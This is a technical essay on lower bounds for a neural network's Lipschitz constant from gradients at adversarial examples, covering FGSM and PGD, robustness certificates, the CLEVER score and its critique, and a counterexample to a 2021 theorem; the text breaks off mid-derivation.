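# Lower bounds on a neural network's Lipschitz constant from gradients at adversarial examples

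## Lipschitz constants, gradients and adversarial examples

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant 3, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times that distance. For a neural network that classifies images, the constant limits how far a small change to the pixels can shift the network's scores. Researchers therefore use it to study adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

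Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical, but a lower bound is easy to compute. The size of the output's gradient at any one input is such a bound, and backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds it in a single pass. In *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) derived a connection between the size of the gradient at adversarial examples and a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. They applied this to adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples made against it, and used the gradient's size to quantify how effective the training was and to decide when to adjust it. Judging that use requires knowing which constant a gradient bounds, in which norm and over which inputs, and what a lower bound can establish about robustness.

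### The constant of a score and of the loss

A network F maps an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel values, to one score per class. These scores, z₁(x), …, z_K(x), are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and the network predicts the most probable class. The training loss L compares the logits with the true label y. Training changes the weights, but here the weights and the label are fixed, so the loss is a function of the input alone, f(x) = L(F(x), y).

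For a real-valued function g and a region S of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is

Lip(g; S) = sup |g(u) − g(v)| / ‖u − v‖, over all pairs u ≠ v in S.

The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds, and ‖·‖ is the norm that measures changes to the input. The constant is global if S contains all inputs and local if S is a smaller region, such as a ball around one image. Shrinking S removes pairs from the comparison, so a local constant never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller.

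Some authors call any number L that satisfies |g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ a Lipschitz constant. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, reserve the name for the smallest such number and call anything larger an upper bound. Their usage is the right one here because a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant bounds that smallest number.

Avant and Morgansen's local constant differs from the one above because they fix one of the two points at a nominal input x₀ and let only the other vary. A gradient inside the region can therefore exceed their constant, though it can never exceed the constant that lets both points vary. The ReLU, the function max(0, t) that most image networks apply between layers, gives an example. For t between −1 and ½, with the fixed point at −½, the largest ratio of output change to input change measured from the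 fixed point is ½, at t = ½, but the function's slope is 1 at every positive t.

The function g can be a single logit, a difference between two logits, or the loss f, and each has its own Lipschitz constant. A statement about "the Lipschitz constant of the network" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which function is meant.

### From the constant to the largest gradient

Most work on adversarial images measures a perturbation by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any entry. An attacker with budget ε can change every pixel by up to ε, and so can reach any input in the ε-ball around x, which is a cube in this norm.

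Measuring inputs in one norm means measuring gradients in another. The input gradient ∇g(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of g with respect to the entries of x, and a small step v changes g by about ∇g(x)·v. The dual norm of a vector a is the largest value of a·v over all steps v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. When the input norm is ℓ∞, every entry of v can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the best choice is the sign of the matching entry of a. The total is then |a₁| + … + |a_d|, which is the ℓ1 norm ‖a‖₁. So the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which g can rise per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation. (The Euclidean norm is its own dual.)

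A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as the ε-ball does. On such a region a differentiable function satisfies

Lip(g; S) = sup ‖∇g(x)‖₁, over all x in S.

To show that the left side cannot be larger, let u and v be any two distinct points in S. By the mean value theorem, there is a point c on the segment between them with g(u) − g(v) = ∇g(c)·(u − v). By the definition of the dual norm, |∇g(c)·(u − v)| ≤ ‖∇g(c)‖₁ ‖u − v‖∞. Since S is convex, c lies in S, so the ratio |g(u) − g(v)| / ‖u − v‖∞ is at most the largest value of ‖∇g‖₁ in S.

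The other direction uses an interior point x with a non-zero gradient. For small h > 0, the step from x to x + h·sign(∇g(x)) stays in S and has ℓ∞ length h. As h shrinks, the ratio of output change to input change tends to ∇g(x)·sign(∇g(x)) = ‖∇g(x)‖₁. Each ratio is at most Lip(g; S), so the limit is too. Attacks often end on the edge of the ball, where the step may leave S. If the gradient is continuous, the bound still holds there, because ‖∇g‖₁ at nearby interior points approaches its value at the edge.

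Only the first half of the argument uses convexity, so the lower bounds hold without it. The first half can fail on a non-convex region. For example, if the region consists of two separate pieces and g is 0 on one and 1 on the other, the gradient is zero everywhere but the Lipschitz constant is positive. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the identity for the Euclidean norm on convex domains and a version for general pairs of dual norms.

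ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists. Luo and colleagues handle these with the Clarke sub-differential, which contains the limits of nearby gradients and their weighted averages. The identity still holds because smooth points near a kink already supply the supremum. Software, however, uses a single number for the derivative of the ReLU at zero, and the chain rule can then produce a result that is not a gradient. If that number is 1, the computed slope of max(0, t) − max(0, −t) at t = 0 is 2, although the function equals t and has slope 1. Inputs rarely land exactly on a kink in practice, but a strict lower bound has to exclude those that do.

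### Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, call x' an adversarial example to an input x if the two inputs lie within a given distance of each other, a human would put both in the same class, and the classifier classifies x correctly and x' incorrectly. In work on training, the term is used more loosely for any input in the ε-ball around x that an attack has chosen to raise the loss, whether or not the predicted class changes. The looser sense applies below because training algorithms use every such input.

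The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, starts from a linear approximation. For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. By the definition of the dual norm, the perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most ε that maximises the right side is ε·sign(∇f(x)). This gives

x' = x + ε·sign(∇f(x)),

with a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. The prediction is good when the gradient barely changes across the ball, a matter of the gradient-Lipschitz constant l_xx, which measures curvature.

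Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇f(xᵗ))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any entry that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the nearest permitted value. The attack starts at x or at a random point in the ball. Image attacks also clip the result to the valid range of pixel values.

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ to perform well against the worst perturbation of each training input:

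minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so the training algorithm runs FGSM or PGD and uses whatever perturbation it finds. Each attack step requires an extra forward and backward pass, so a training update with ten PGD steps takes roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary one. For this reason, Wang and colleagues begin with few steps and add more as training goes on.

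### What bounds from above and below are good for

The margin m(x) is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. It is positive exactly when the network classifies x correctly with no tie. Let Λ be the margin's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. For any perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − Λ‖δ‖∞.

If ‖δ‖∞ < m(x)/Λ, the right side is positive and the prediction stands. No perturbation smaller than the margin divided by the margin's Lipschitz constant can change the class. Petersen and Zech prove this for two classes. Luo and colleagues give a version for many classes that starts from the constant of the whole logit vector. In the ℓ∞ norm it costs an extra factor of 2, because the true logit can fall while a rival rises by the same amount. (In one passage they describe a radius of this kind as an upper limit on adversarial perturbations. It is a lower limit on the size of any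 perturbation that succeeds.)

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both by ten and changes neither the certified radius nor any prediction.

In practice Λ is unknown, so the certificate must use a bound instead. An upper bound U ≥ Λ gives a radius m(x)/U no larger than the true m(x)/Λ, so the certificate is conservative but still valid. A lower bound can give a radius that is too large, in which case the guarantee fails. Suppose the margin along some direction starts at 1, falls with slope 0.1 until distance 0.1, and then falls with slope 10. The gradient at the starting point is 0.1, which would give a safe radius of 10, but the class changes at a distance of about 0.2. The true constant, 10, gives a radius of 0.1, which is valid and about half the distance at which the class changes.

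A lower bound refutes any claimed upper bound that lies below it. It also limits the certificate m(x)/Λ, which can be at most m(x) divided by the lower bound. A high lower bound does not prove that an attack exists, because the function may be steepest far from any decision boundary, and a low one does not rule out a steep slope at an unmeasured input.

Luo and colleagues report that computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives an upper bound and takes little computation. However, in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite cases where this bound exceeds the true constant by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰, and they construct a chain of two ReLUs for which the product is 10⁶ and the true constant is 0.

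Local constants can give tighter guarantees. If Λ_R is the margin's Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius R around x, then no perturbation smaller than both R and m(x)/Λ_R changes the class. Petersen and Zech choose R to maximise the smaller of these two values. The anchored constant is enough for this guarantee, since one of the two points compared is always x. On large image networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16, Avant and Morgansen obtained adversarial guarantees orders of magnitude tighter with their local bounds than with the global one. Global bounds are still common in training. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) penalises the Lipschitz constant to widen margins, but lists its reliance on global constants as a limitation because they can be conservative.

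The loss also gives a certificate. Under cross-entropy, f(x) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. If f(x) < log 2, that probability exceeds one half, so the prediction is correct, and no perturbation smaller than (log 2 − f(x)) / Lip(f) changes it. This radius is at most log 2 / Lip(f), however confident the network is, and the margin usually gives a better guarantee.

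### A linear classifier with logistic loss

One model is simple enough to work out every quantity above by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, the classifier predicts the sign of w·x for a fixed weight vector w, the margin is y w·x, and the loss is

f(x) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

Differentiating gives ∇f(x) = −y s w, where s = σ(−y w·x) and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The factor s is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. Hence

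‖∇f(x)‖₁ = s‖w‖₁.

Since s lies strictly between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 on badly misclassified inputs, the loss has global Lipschitz constant ‖w‖₁, but its gradient norm is below ‖w‖₁ at every input. The margin has the same Lipschitz constant, and its gradient has norm ‖w‖₁ everywhere. The loss gradient can be small because the weights are small or because the classifier is confident and right. With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a sum of gradients of logit differences, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding wrong class, and it can be small for the same two reasons.

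The worst perturbation in the ball is δ = −ε y sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. FGSM finds it in one step, because the sign of the gradient is the same at every input. The inner maximum of adversarial training therefore has a closed form, log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), and training lowers this maximum by widening the margin or by shrinking ‖w‖₁.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₁ = 30.72. For an image with margin 0.9, the certificate gives a safe radius of 0.9/30.72, about 7.5 grey levels out of 255. This radius is exact in this model, because a perturbation of that size in the worst direction brings the margin to zero. The certificate from the loss gives a radius of only 2.9 grey levels. An attack with ε = 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.96 and flips the class, although each pixel changes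 the margin very little. Petersen and Zech use the same construction to show why high-dimensional inputs make linear classifiers easy to fool.

Between the original image and the adversarial example, s rises from 0.29 to 0.52 and the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient rises from 8.9 to 15.8. Because s grows as the margin falls, the gradient within the ε-ball is largest at the adversarial example, so 15.8 is also the local Lipschitz constant of the loss over the ball. The global constant is nearly twice as large.

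## Lower bounds from a single adversarial example

An attack on an image x produces an adversarial example x' and the losses f(x) and f(x'), and one more backward pass computes the gradient at x'. These give two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the loss, one from the size of the gradient at x' and one from the rise in the loss between x and x'.

### The gradient bound and the difference-quotient bound

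Let B be the ε-ball around x, and suppose for now that f has a continuous gradient on B. The gradient bound is

‖∇f(x')‖₁ ≤ Lip(f; B).

This follows at once from the earlier identity between the constant and the largest gradient norm in the region.

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, so the absolute value of each partial derivative of f at x' is also a lower bound on Lip(f; B). On images, this bound is much weaker than the one from the ℓ1 norm. For the linear classifier with 3,072 pixel values described above, each partial derivative at the adversarial example has absolute value 0.005, whereas the ℓ1 norm is 15.8.

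The difference-quotient bound is

(f(x') − f(x)) / ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ Lip(f; B).

This inequality follows from the definition, because the constant is the supremum of all such ratios and the left side is no larger than one of them. It doesn't involve a derivative, so it also holds for networks with kinks. When the attack uses its whole budget, the left side is the rise in the loss divided by ε. The quotient also gives a lower bound on the anchored constant of Avant and Morgansen, because one of its two points is x, but the gradient at x' might not give one.

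The mean value theorem connects the two bounds. It gives a point c between x and x' with f(x') − f(x) = ∇f(c)·(x' − x), so by the definition of the dual norm

(f(x') − f(x)) / ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ‖∇f(c)‖₁.

A large rise in the loss therefore proves that the gradient is large somewhere on the segment, though not necessarily at x'. The quotient is the average slope along the segment, and the slope at x' can be larger or smaller. For the linear classifier with logistic loss, the slope increases from x to x'. The gradient norm is 8.9 at x and 15.8 at x', and the quotient is 12.3, so the gradient at x' gives the better bound. Both bounds are valid, so anyone who has computed both can use the larger.

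The slope of the loss also depends on how confident the network is. Under cross-entropy a single division removes that effect. In the weighted sum of logit-difference gradients that makes up the loss gradient, the weights add up to 1 − exp(−f(x')), the total probability of the wrong classes. Hence at least one logit difference has a Lipschitz constant no smaller than

‖∇f(x')‖₁ / (1 − exp(−f(x'))).

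In the linear classifier this turns 15.8 into 30.7, the exact constant of the margin.

### A small gradient next to a steep slope

The single-input function f(x) = σ(100(x − a)), where σ is the logistic function, rises from almost 0 to almost 1 within a short distance of a. If the clean input is x = a − 0.1 and ε = 0.2, FGSM moves to x' = a + 0.1 because the slope at x is positive.

The derivative of σ is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the slope of f is 100σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) with t = 100(x − a). At x' this is 100σ(10)(1 − σ(10)), about 0.0045. The function rises by 0.9999 over a distance of 0.2, so the quotient is about 5. The slope is steepest at a, where it equals the true Lipschitz constant, 100 · ½ · ½ = 25. The gradient bound is therefore too low by a factor of about 5,500, and the quotient by a factor of about 5. The points given by the mean value theorem, where the slope equals the quotient, are at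 about a − 0.029 and a + 0.029, well away from x'.

Replacing 100 with a larger number k makes both bounds looser. As k grows, the slope at x' tends to 0 and the quotient tends to 5, while the constant k/4 grows without limit. So neither a small gradient at x' nor a small quotient shows that the constant is small. Ruling out a steep slope nearby requires a bound on the curvature.

This plateau appears when the loss itself levels off, as the probability of the wrong class does, or when the logits level off because a sigmoid unit inside the network saturates. Cross-entropy alone does not produce it. If a two-class network's logit difference in favour of the wrong class is 100(x − a), its cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(100(x − a))), and the slope at x' is 99.995, close to the Lipschitz constant of 100.

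### ReLU networks

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so it can be zero at x' and large at an input right beside it. For example, the function max(0, 100(x − a)) has slope 0 just below a and slope 100 just above it.

The lower bounds still hold despite these jumps. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz continuous function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero. For inputs where the gradient doesn't exist, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which extends the Clarke sub-differential to functions with several outputs. For a function with one output, such as the loss, the elements of this Jacobian are generalised gradients. At the kink of max(0, t), they are all the numbers from 0 to 1.

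Every generalised gradient obeys the gradient bound, because it is an average of limits of gradients at nearby points. Those gradients have norms no larger than the Lipschitz constant, and neither taking limits nor averaging can raise a norm above it. Jordan and Dimakis prove more strongly that the local Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the norms of the generalised Jacobians, for any choice of norms and any number of outputs. They state this for every open set, but the set must also be convex, as the earlier example of a region in two pieces shows. The interior of the ε-ball is convex, so the equality holds there.

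In the earlier example, software computed a false slope because both ReLUs switch at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule always returns a generalised gradient if the network is in general position. A network is in general position if the switching surfaces of any k ReLUs meet only in pieces of dimension d − k, where d is the number of input entries. Almost all choices of weights satisfy this condition.

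"Almost all" refers to weights that vary freely. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in the image, so they form a set of measure zero among all ReLU networks, and the theorem's conclusion may not hold for them. For instance, a filter without a bias term outputs exactly zero on a black patch of the image, and ReLU has no derivative at zero. The difference quotient avoids this problem because it uses no derivative.

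### Gradients at clean and attacked images

If networks were typically steepest at adversarial examples, gradients there would give clearly higher lower bounds than gradients at clean images. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the two, using the Euclidean norm and the whole vector of outputs instead of the loss. In place of the gradient, it uses the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of all the outputs. This norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a small input step, and its largest value over a set of inputs is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

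They trained six convolutional networks of increasing width, without adversarial examples, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. They then attacked the training images with 1,000 steps of PGD, limiting each perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5. For each network they recorded the largest Jacobian norm at clean images, the largest at attacked images, and the largest difference quotient between an image and its attacked version.

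| Network width | Jacobian, clean images | Jacobian, attacked images | Difference quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.29 | 139.54 | 118.21 |
| 7 | 633.68 | 658.03 | 507.00 |
| 10 | 756.37 | 739.00 | 601.16 |
| 20 | 172.15 | 173.07 | 140.54 |
| 30 | 123.61 | 129.13 | 102.74 |
| 40 | 106.35 | 102.14 | 86.84 |

The attacked images gave a higher bound than the clean images for three networks and a lower one for the other three, and the difference never exceeded 6%. The quotient was the lowest figure for every network, 17 to 21% below the bound from clean images. Khromov and Singh also varied the strength of the attack, and the bounds stayed close together even as the loss on attacked test images rose considerably.

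The evidence comes from one random seed per network. Each figure is a maximum over a set of images, so the gradients at individual images may have changed a lot without changing the maximum. PGD also searches for a high loss rather than a steep slope, so it is not designed to produce a tight bound.

Difference quotients gave even weaker lower bounds when the two points were different training inputs. Khromov and Singh tracked one fully connected network as it trained on MNIST1D, a set of synthetic signals with 40 entries each. After 50,000 epochs, the network's largest Jacobian norm was 19.39, while the largest difference quotient over all pairs of training inputs was 8.84.

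Khromov and Singh argue that the largest gradient at training inputs is close to the Lipschitz constant over the data and its neighbourhood, which is the one that matters in practice. Their clearest example is a classifier with two inputs, trained on 45 points from three overlapping classes. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over a million points spread across the input square, while multiplying the norms of the layers gave an upper bound of 389.1. The slope was steepest near the decision boundary, and the training points lay close to it.

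No feasible sample covers the space of images as densely as a million points cover a square. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms for ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and averaged them in pairs. The norms at the averaged images were less than twice as high as at the originals. Both sets of norms give only lower bounds, so the true constant could still be far above them. The maximum norm also keeps growing as images are added. On average, a random subset of 50,000 images gave a bound 21% below the one from the full training set, and a subset of 400,000 gave one 6% below.

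Jordan and Dimakis measured the gap directly by computing the exact local constant with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The largest gradient norm at random inputs fell 42% short of the exact constant for small ReLU networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and 33% short for small networks trained on synthetic data. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for every network an estimate of the ℓ∞ constant to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size, though good estimates for particular networks remain possible.

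### CLEVER and the safe radius

The largest sampled gradient keeps growing with the sample size, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extrapolated to its limit in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their robustness score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), uses this limit to estimate the certified radius, which is the margin divided by its local Lipschitz constant.

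For an image x₀ and a rival class j, let g be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of class j. The algorithm draws 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R = 5 around x₀, computes the dual norm of ∇g at each, and keeps the largest value. It repeats this for 500 batches, which takes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, restricts the shapes that the distribution of such batch maxima can approach. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull distribution because it has a finite upper end, as the norm of a bounded gradient must. The probability that a batch maximum is at most t is then

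G(t) = exp(−((u − t)/s)ᵏ) for t < u, and 1 for t ≥ u.

The algorithm fits u, s and k to the 500 maxima and takes the endpoint u as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The score is g(x₀)/u, capped at R. If the attacker may aim for any wrong class, the score is the smallest value over all those classes.

Weng and colleagues tested statistically whether the observed maxima fit a reverse Weibull distribution, and for nearly all images the test did not reject it. However, a good fit gives little information about any small, steep region that the samples missed.

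The largest sampled gradient norm is a lower bound on the local constant, so using it without extrapolation can only make the radius too large. Extrapolation raises the estimate, but possibly by too little or too much. In the comparison by Jordan and Dimakis, CLEVER's estimate was 37% below the exact constant for the networks that separate 1s from 7s and 28% above it for those trained on synthetic data. An estimate 37% too low overstates the certified radius by 59%. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, also warn that sampling usually underestimates the constant and that extreme value theory does not fix this in high dimensions. Their method computes a guaranteed upper bound instead.

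The original CLEVER experiments include clear cases where the score overstates the safe radius, because an attack succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the score. Weng and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet photographs with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. With Euclidean perturbations, the score was too high for 15 to 25% of the images on Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% on ResNet-50 and MobileNet. They report that on Inception-v3 the score exceeded the successful perturbation by only a fairly small amount. They found no such case in the ℓ∞ norm, but there the average score was at most a third of the average successful perturbation, and a stronger attack could still find a case.

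They also compared CLEVER with an older method that estimates the constant from difference quotients between random pairs of points. For one network on handwritten digits, the older method gave a safe ℓ∞ radius of 5.3, although no pixel can change by more than 1. In high dimensions, a random step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. In the linear classifier above, moving each of the 3,072 pixel values up or down at random typically changes the margin about 55 times less than an adversarial step of the same ℓ∞ size. The quotient between x and x' avoids this weakness because the direction from x to x' comes from the attack.

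### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a network on which the estimate fails. He took a vulnerable network and added a first step that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 levels. This barely reduces the network's accuracy and leaves it about as easy to attack. But the rounded input changes only where a pixel value crosses from one level to the next, so the gradient of the combined function is zero at almost every input. The sampled gradients are then all zero, and the score takes its highest possible value.

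CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced every jump with a short, steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps raises the Lipschitz constant and lowers the chance that a random point lands on one, so the probability of observing any non-zero gradient can become arbitrarily small. For images the ramps have to be very narrow, because an image has thousands of pixel values and each could land on a ramp. If the ramps take up a fifth of each step, as in Goodfellow's illustration, then about 600 of 3,072 pixel values lie on a ramp at a typical random point.

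Rounding error can cause the same failure without a deliberate staircase. In the steep sigmoid example, software that evaluates σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) in 32-bit arithmetic returns a slope of exactly zero from about a + 0.18 onwards. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed. This is a form of gradient masking, which can also make gradient size an unreliable measure of training.

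Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied with three arguments. First, CLEVER uses gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. Second, random points spread over a ball are likely to fall outside any small region where the gradient carries no information. Third, they intend the score for network designers, who know how the network processes its input and can bypass a rounding step by applying it on the forward pass and treating it as the identity function on the backward pass. This approximation is reasonable because the rounded image is close to the original.

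They tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet photographs. One version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 before classifying the image, and another applied JPEG compression to the image first. If the masking had distorted the score, the score would have risen. For attacks aimed at the second most likely class, it fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with 3-bit colour and to 0.115 with JPEG. Across all the target classes, it fell by 19 to 28%.

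The reply handles the staircase when the user knows it is there, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. The resulting estimate describes the network after the rounding step, because the combined function has no finite Lipschitz constant. Using logits does not help when units deeper inside the network saturate. It also does not help with the gradient of the loss, which Wang and colleagues measure and which shrinks whenever the network is confident and correct. Goodfellow's general objection still stands, because sampled gradients give no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

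## The 2021 theorem and the constant it bounds

The lower bounds so far concern the slope of the loss and require almost no assumptions. Wang and colleagues also start from the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at an adversarial example, but they divide it by a distance, so their result bounds a different constant. Their theorem requires stronger assumptions, at least one of which ReLU networks usually violate.

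### Statement and proof

Wang and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Lipschitz continuous. For all inputs x and x̂,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x̂)‖_p ≤ l_xx ‖x − x̂‖_q,

where l_xx is a positive constant and ‖·‖_p is the dual norm of ‖·‖_q. For attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, q is ∞ and p is 1. They also assume that f has a stationary point x*, an input at which ∇f(x*) = 0. Their Theorem 1 states that every adversarial example x' in the ε-ball around a training image x then satisfies

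‖∇f(x')‖₁ / (2ε|x|) ≤ l_xx.

Here |x| is the size of x, which for an image is the number of entries.

The proof applies the Lipschitz condition to x' and x*:

‖∇f(x') − ∇f(x*)‖₁ ≤ l_xx ‖x' − x*‖∞.

Because ∇f(x*) = 0, the left side is just ‖∇f(x')‖₁. On the right side, the triangle inequality splits the distance at the clean image x:

‖x' − x*‖∞ ≤ ‖x' − x‖∞ + ‖x − x*‖∞.

Wang and colleagues bound each of these two distances by ε|x|. The right side is then at most l_xx · 2ε|x|, and dividing by 2ε|x| gives the theorem.

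The bound on ‖x' − x‖∞ follows from the attacker's budget. The bound on ‖x − x*‖∞ holds only if the stationary point also lies close to x, but the assumption allows it to lie anywhere.

A one-input network shows that this gap matters. Let F(x) = x, with target 0 and squared-error loss, so that f(x) = x²/2. The gradient at x is x, l_xx is 1, and 0 is a stationary point, so both assumptions hold. Take ε = 0.03. From a clean input of 0.03, the attack moves to x' = 0.06, and the theorem's lower bound is 0.06/0.06 = 1, which equals l_xx. From a clean input of 0.97, the attack moves to x' = 1, and the theorem's lower bound is 1/0.06, or about 16.7, which exceeds the true value of 1.

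The theorem is therefore false as stated, but it becomes true if the assumption places x* inside the ε-ball. For a stationary point farther away, the first step of the proof still gives

‖∇f(x')‖₁ / ‖x' − x*‖∞ ≤ l_xx.

Pixel values scaled to [0, 1] can differ by at most 1, so a stationary point anywhere among the valid images gives l_xx ≥ ‖∇f(x')‖₁. At ε = 8/255, this bound is about 16 times weaker than ‖∇f(x')‖₁/(2ε).

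### Slope and curvature

Wang and colleagues call l_xx the Lipschitz constant of the network F_θ and later a "local Lipschitz constant". But their assumption makes it the Lipschitz constant of the *gradient*, so it limits how fast the gradient can change but not how large it can be.

Slopes and l_xx also have different units. A slope is a change in loss per unit of pixel value, and l_xx is a change in slope per unit of pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every slope becomes 255 times smaller and l_xx 255² = 65,025 times smaller. The theorem divides the gradient norm by 2ε, which turns a slope into a curvature.

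Some simple functions of one input show how far apart the two constants can be. In the table, σ is the logistic function and a is any fixed number.

| Loss f(x) | Lipschitz constant of f | l_xx | Stationary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 100 | 0 | none |
| 0.0001 · sin(1000x) | 0.1 | 100 | infinitely many |
| log(1 + exp(−x)) | 1 | 0.25 | none |
| σ(100(x − a)) | 25 | 962 | none |
| 100 · max(0, x − a) | 100 | infinite | all x below a |

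The straight line is a thousand times steeper than the sine wave but has no curvature at all.

According to its abstract, the 2021 paper gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The gradient bound from the previous section, ‖∇f(x')‖₁ ≤ Lip(f; B), already gives a lower bound on the loss's Lipschitz constant over the ε-ball B, without requiring a stationary point or a bound on the curvature. Theorem 1 is a separate result about l_xx.

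Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish a network's Lipschitz constant, L_f, from the Lipschitz constant of its derivative, L_Df, which they call the curvature constant. For a twice-differentiable network, the curvature constant is the largest norm of the second derivative. Their robustness certificates show what each constant contributes.

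Let m be the margin of a correctly classified image against one rival class, g the dual norm of the margin's gradient at that image, and C an upper bound on the margin's curvature constant. A perturbation of size r lowers the margin by at most gr + Cr²/2. The rival class therefore cannot win while r is smaller than

(−g + √(g² + 2Cm)) / C.

In the steepest direction the margin falls by at least gr − Cr²/2. If g² is at least 2Cm, the margin must reach zero by the time r equals

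(g − √(g² − 2Cm)) / C.

With m = 1, g = 10 and C = 20, the distance to the boundary with this rival is between 0.092 and 0.113. Both bounds approach m/g = 0.1 as C approaches zero. Low curvature therefore makes the distance predictable from the gradient, but the distance can still be short.

High curvature makes the guaranteed radius smaller. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) illustrates this with several one-dimensional losses that have the same value and gradient at a clean input. When the loss curves upwards more sharply, a smaller perturbation takes it past the threshold for misclassification. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the smallest successful perturbation depend on both the gradient and the curvature.

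A certificate based on curvature can be better than one based on slope alone. In the numerical example, suppose the margin's Lipschitz constant, anchored at the image, is 20. The slope certificate then gives a radius of 1/20 = 0.05. The curvature certificate is at least as large whenever C is at most 400, by a condition that Entesari and colleagues prove. Both certificates need upper bounds on their constants, but Theorem 1 gives only a lower bound.

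### The factor |x|

The attacker's budget limits the ℓ∞ distance between x and x' to ε, however many entries the image has. A factor equal to the number of entries would belong in a proof that measures inputs in the ℓ1 norm, where 3,072 changes of size ε add up to 3,072ε. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the ℓ∞ norm for inputs, so with x* in the ε-ball it gives the stronger bound

‖∇f(x')‖₁ / (2ε) ≤ l_xx.

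Wang and colleagues used ε = 8/255 and colour images with 3,072 entries. For a gradient norm of 1, the bound is 15.9 without the factor and 0.005 with it.

The extra factor divides the lower bound by 3,072, which weakens a correct bound but doesn't make it false. It also doesn't affect how Wang and colleagues use the theorem in training, because they observe that 2ε|x| is constant for a fixed training set, drop it, and track only the sum of the gradient norms. However, the factor can make the printed inequality hold in cases where the proof fails.

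### Losses without a stationary point

If the loss is f(x) = w·x for a fixed non-zero vector w, its gradient is w everywhere. The slope can be arbitrarily large, but l_xx is 0 and there is no stationary point. The theorem does not apply to this loss, and its conclusion would be false because it would mean that a positive number is at most zero.

The linear classifier with logistic loss gives a more realistic case. Its gradient is −y s w, where s is the probability of the wrong class. Moving the input changes s as well, and differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

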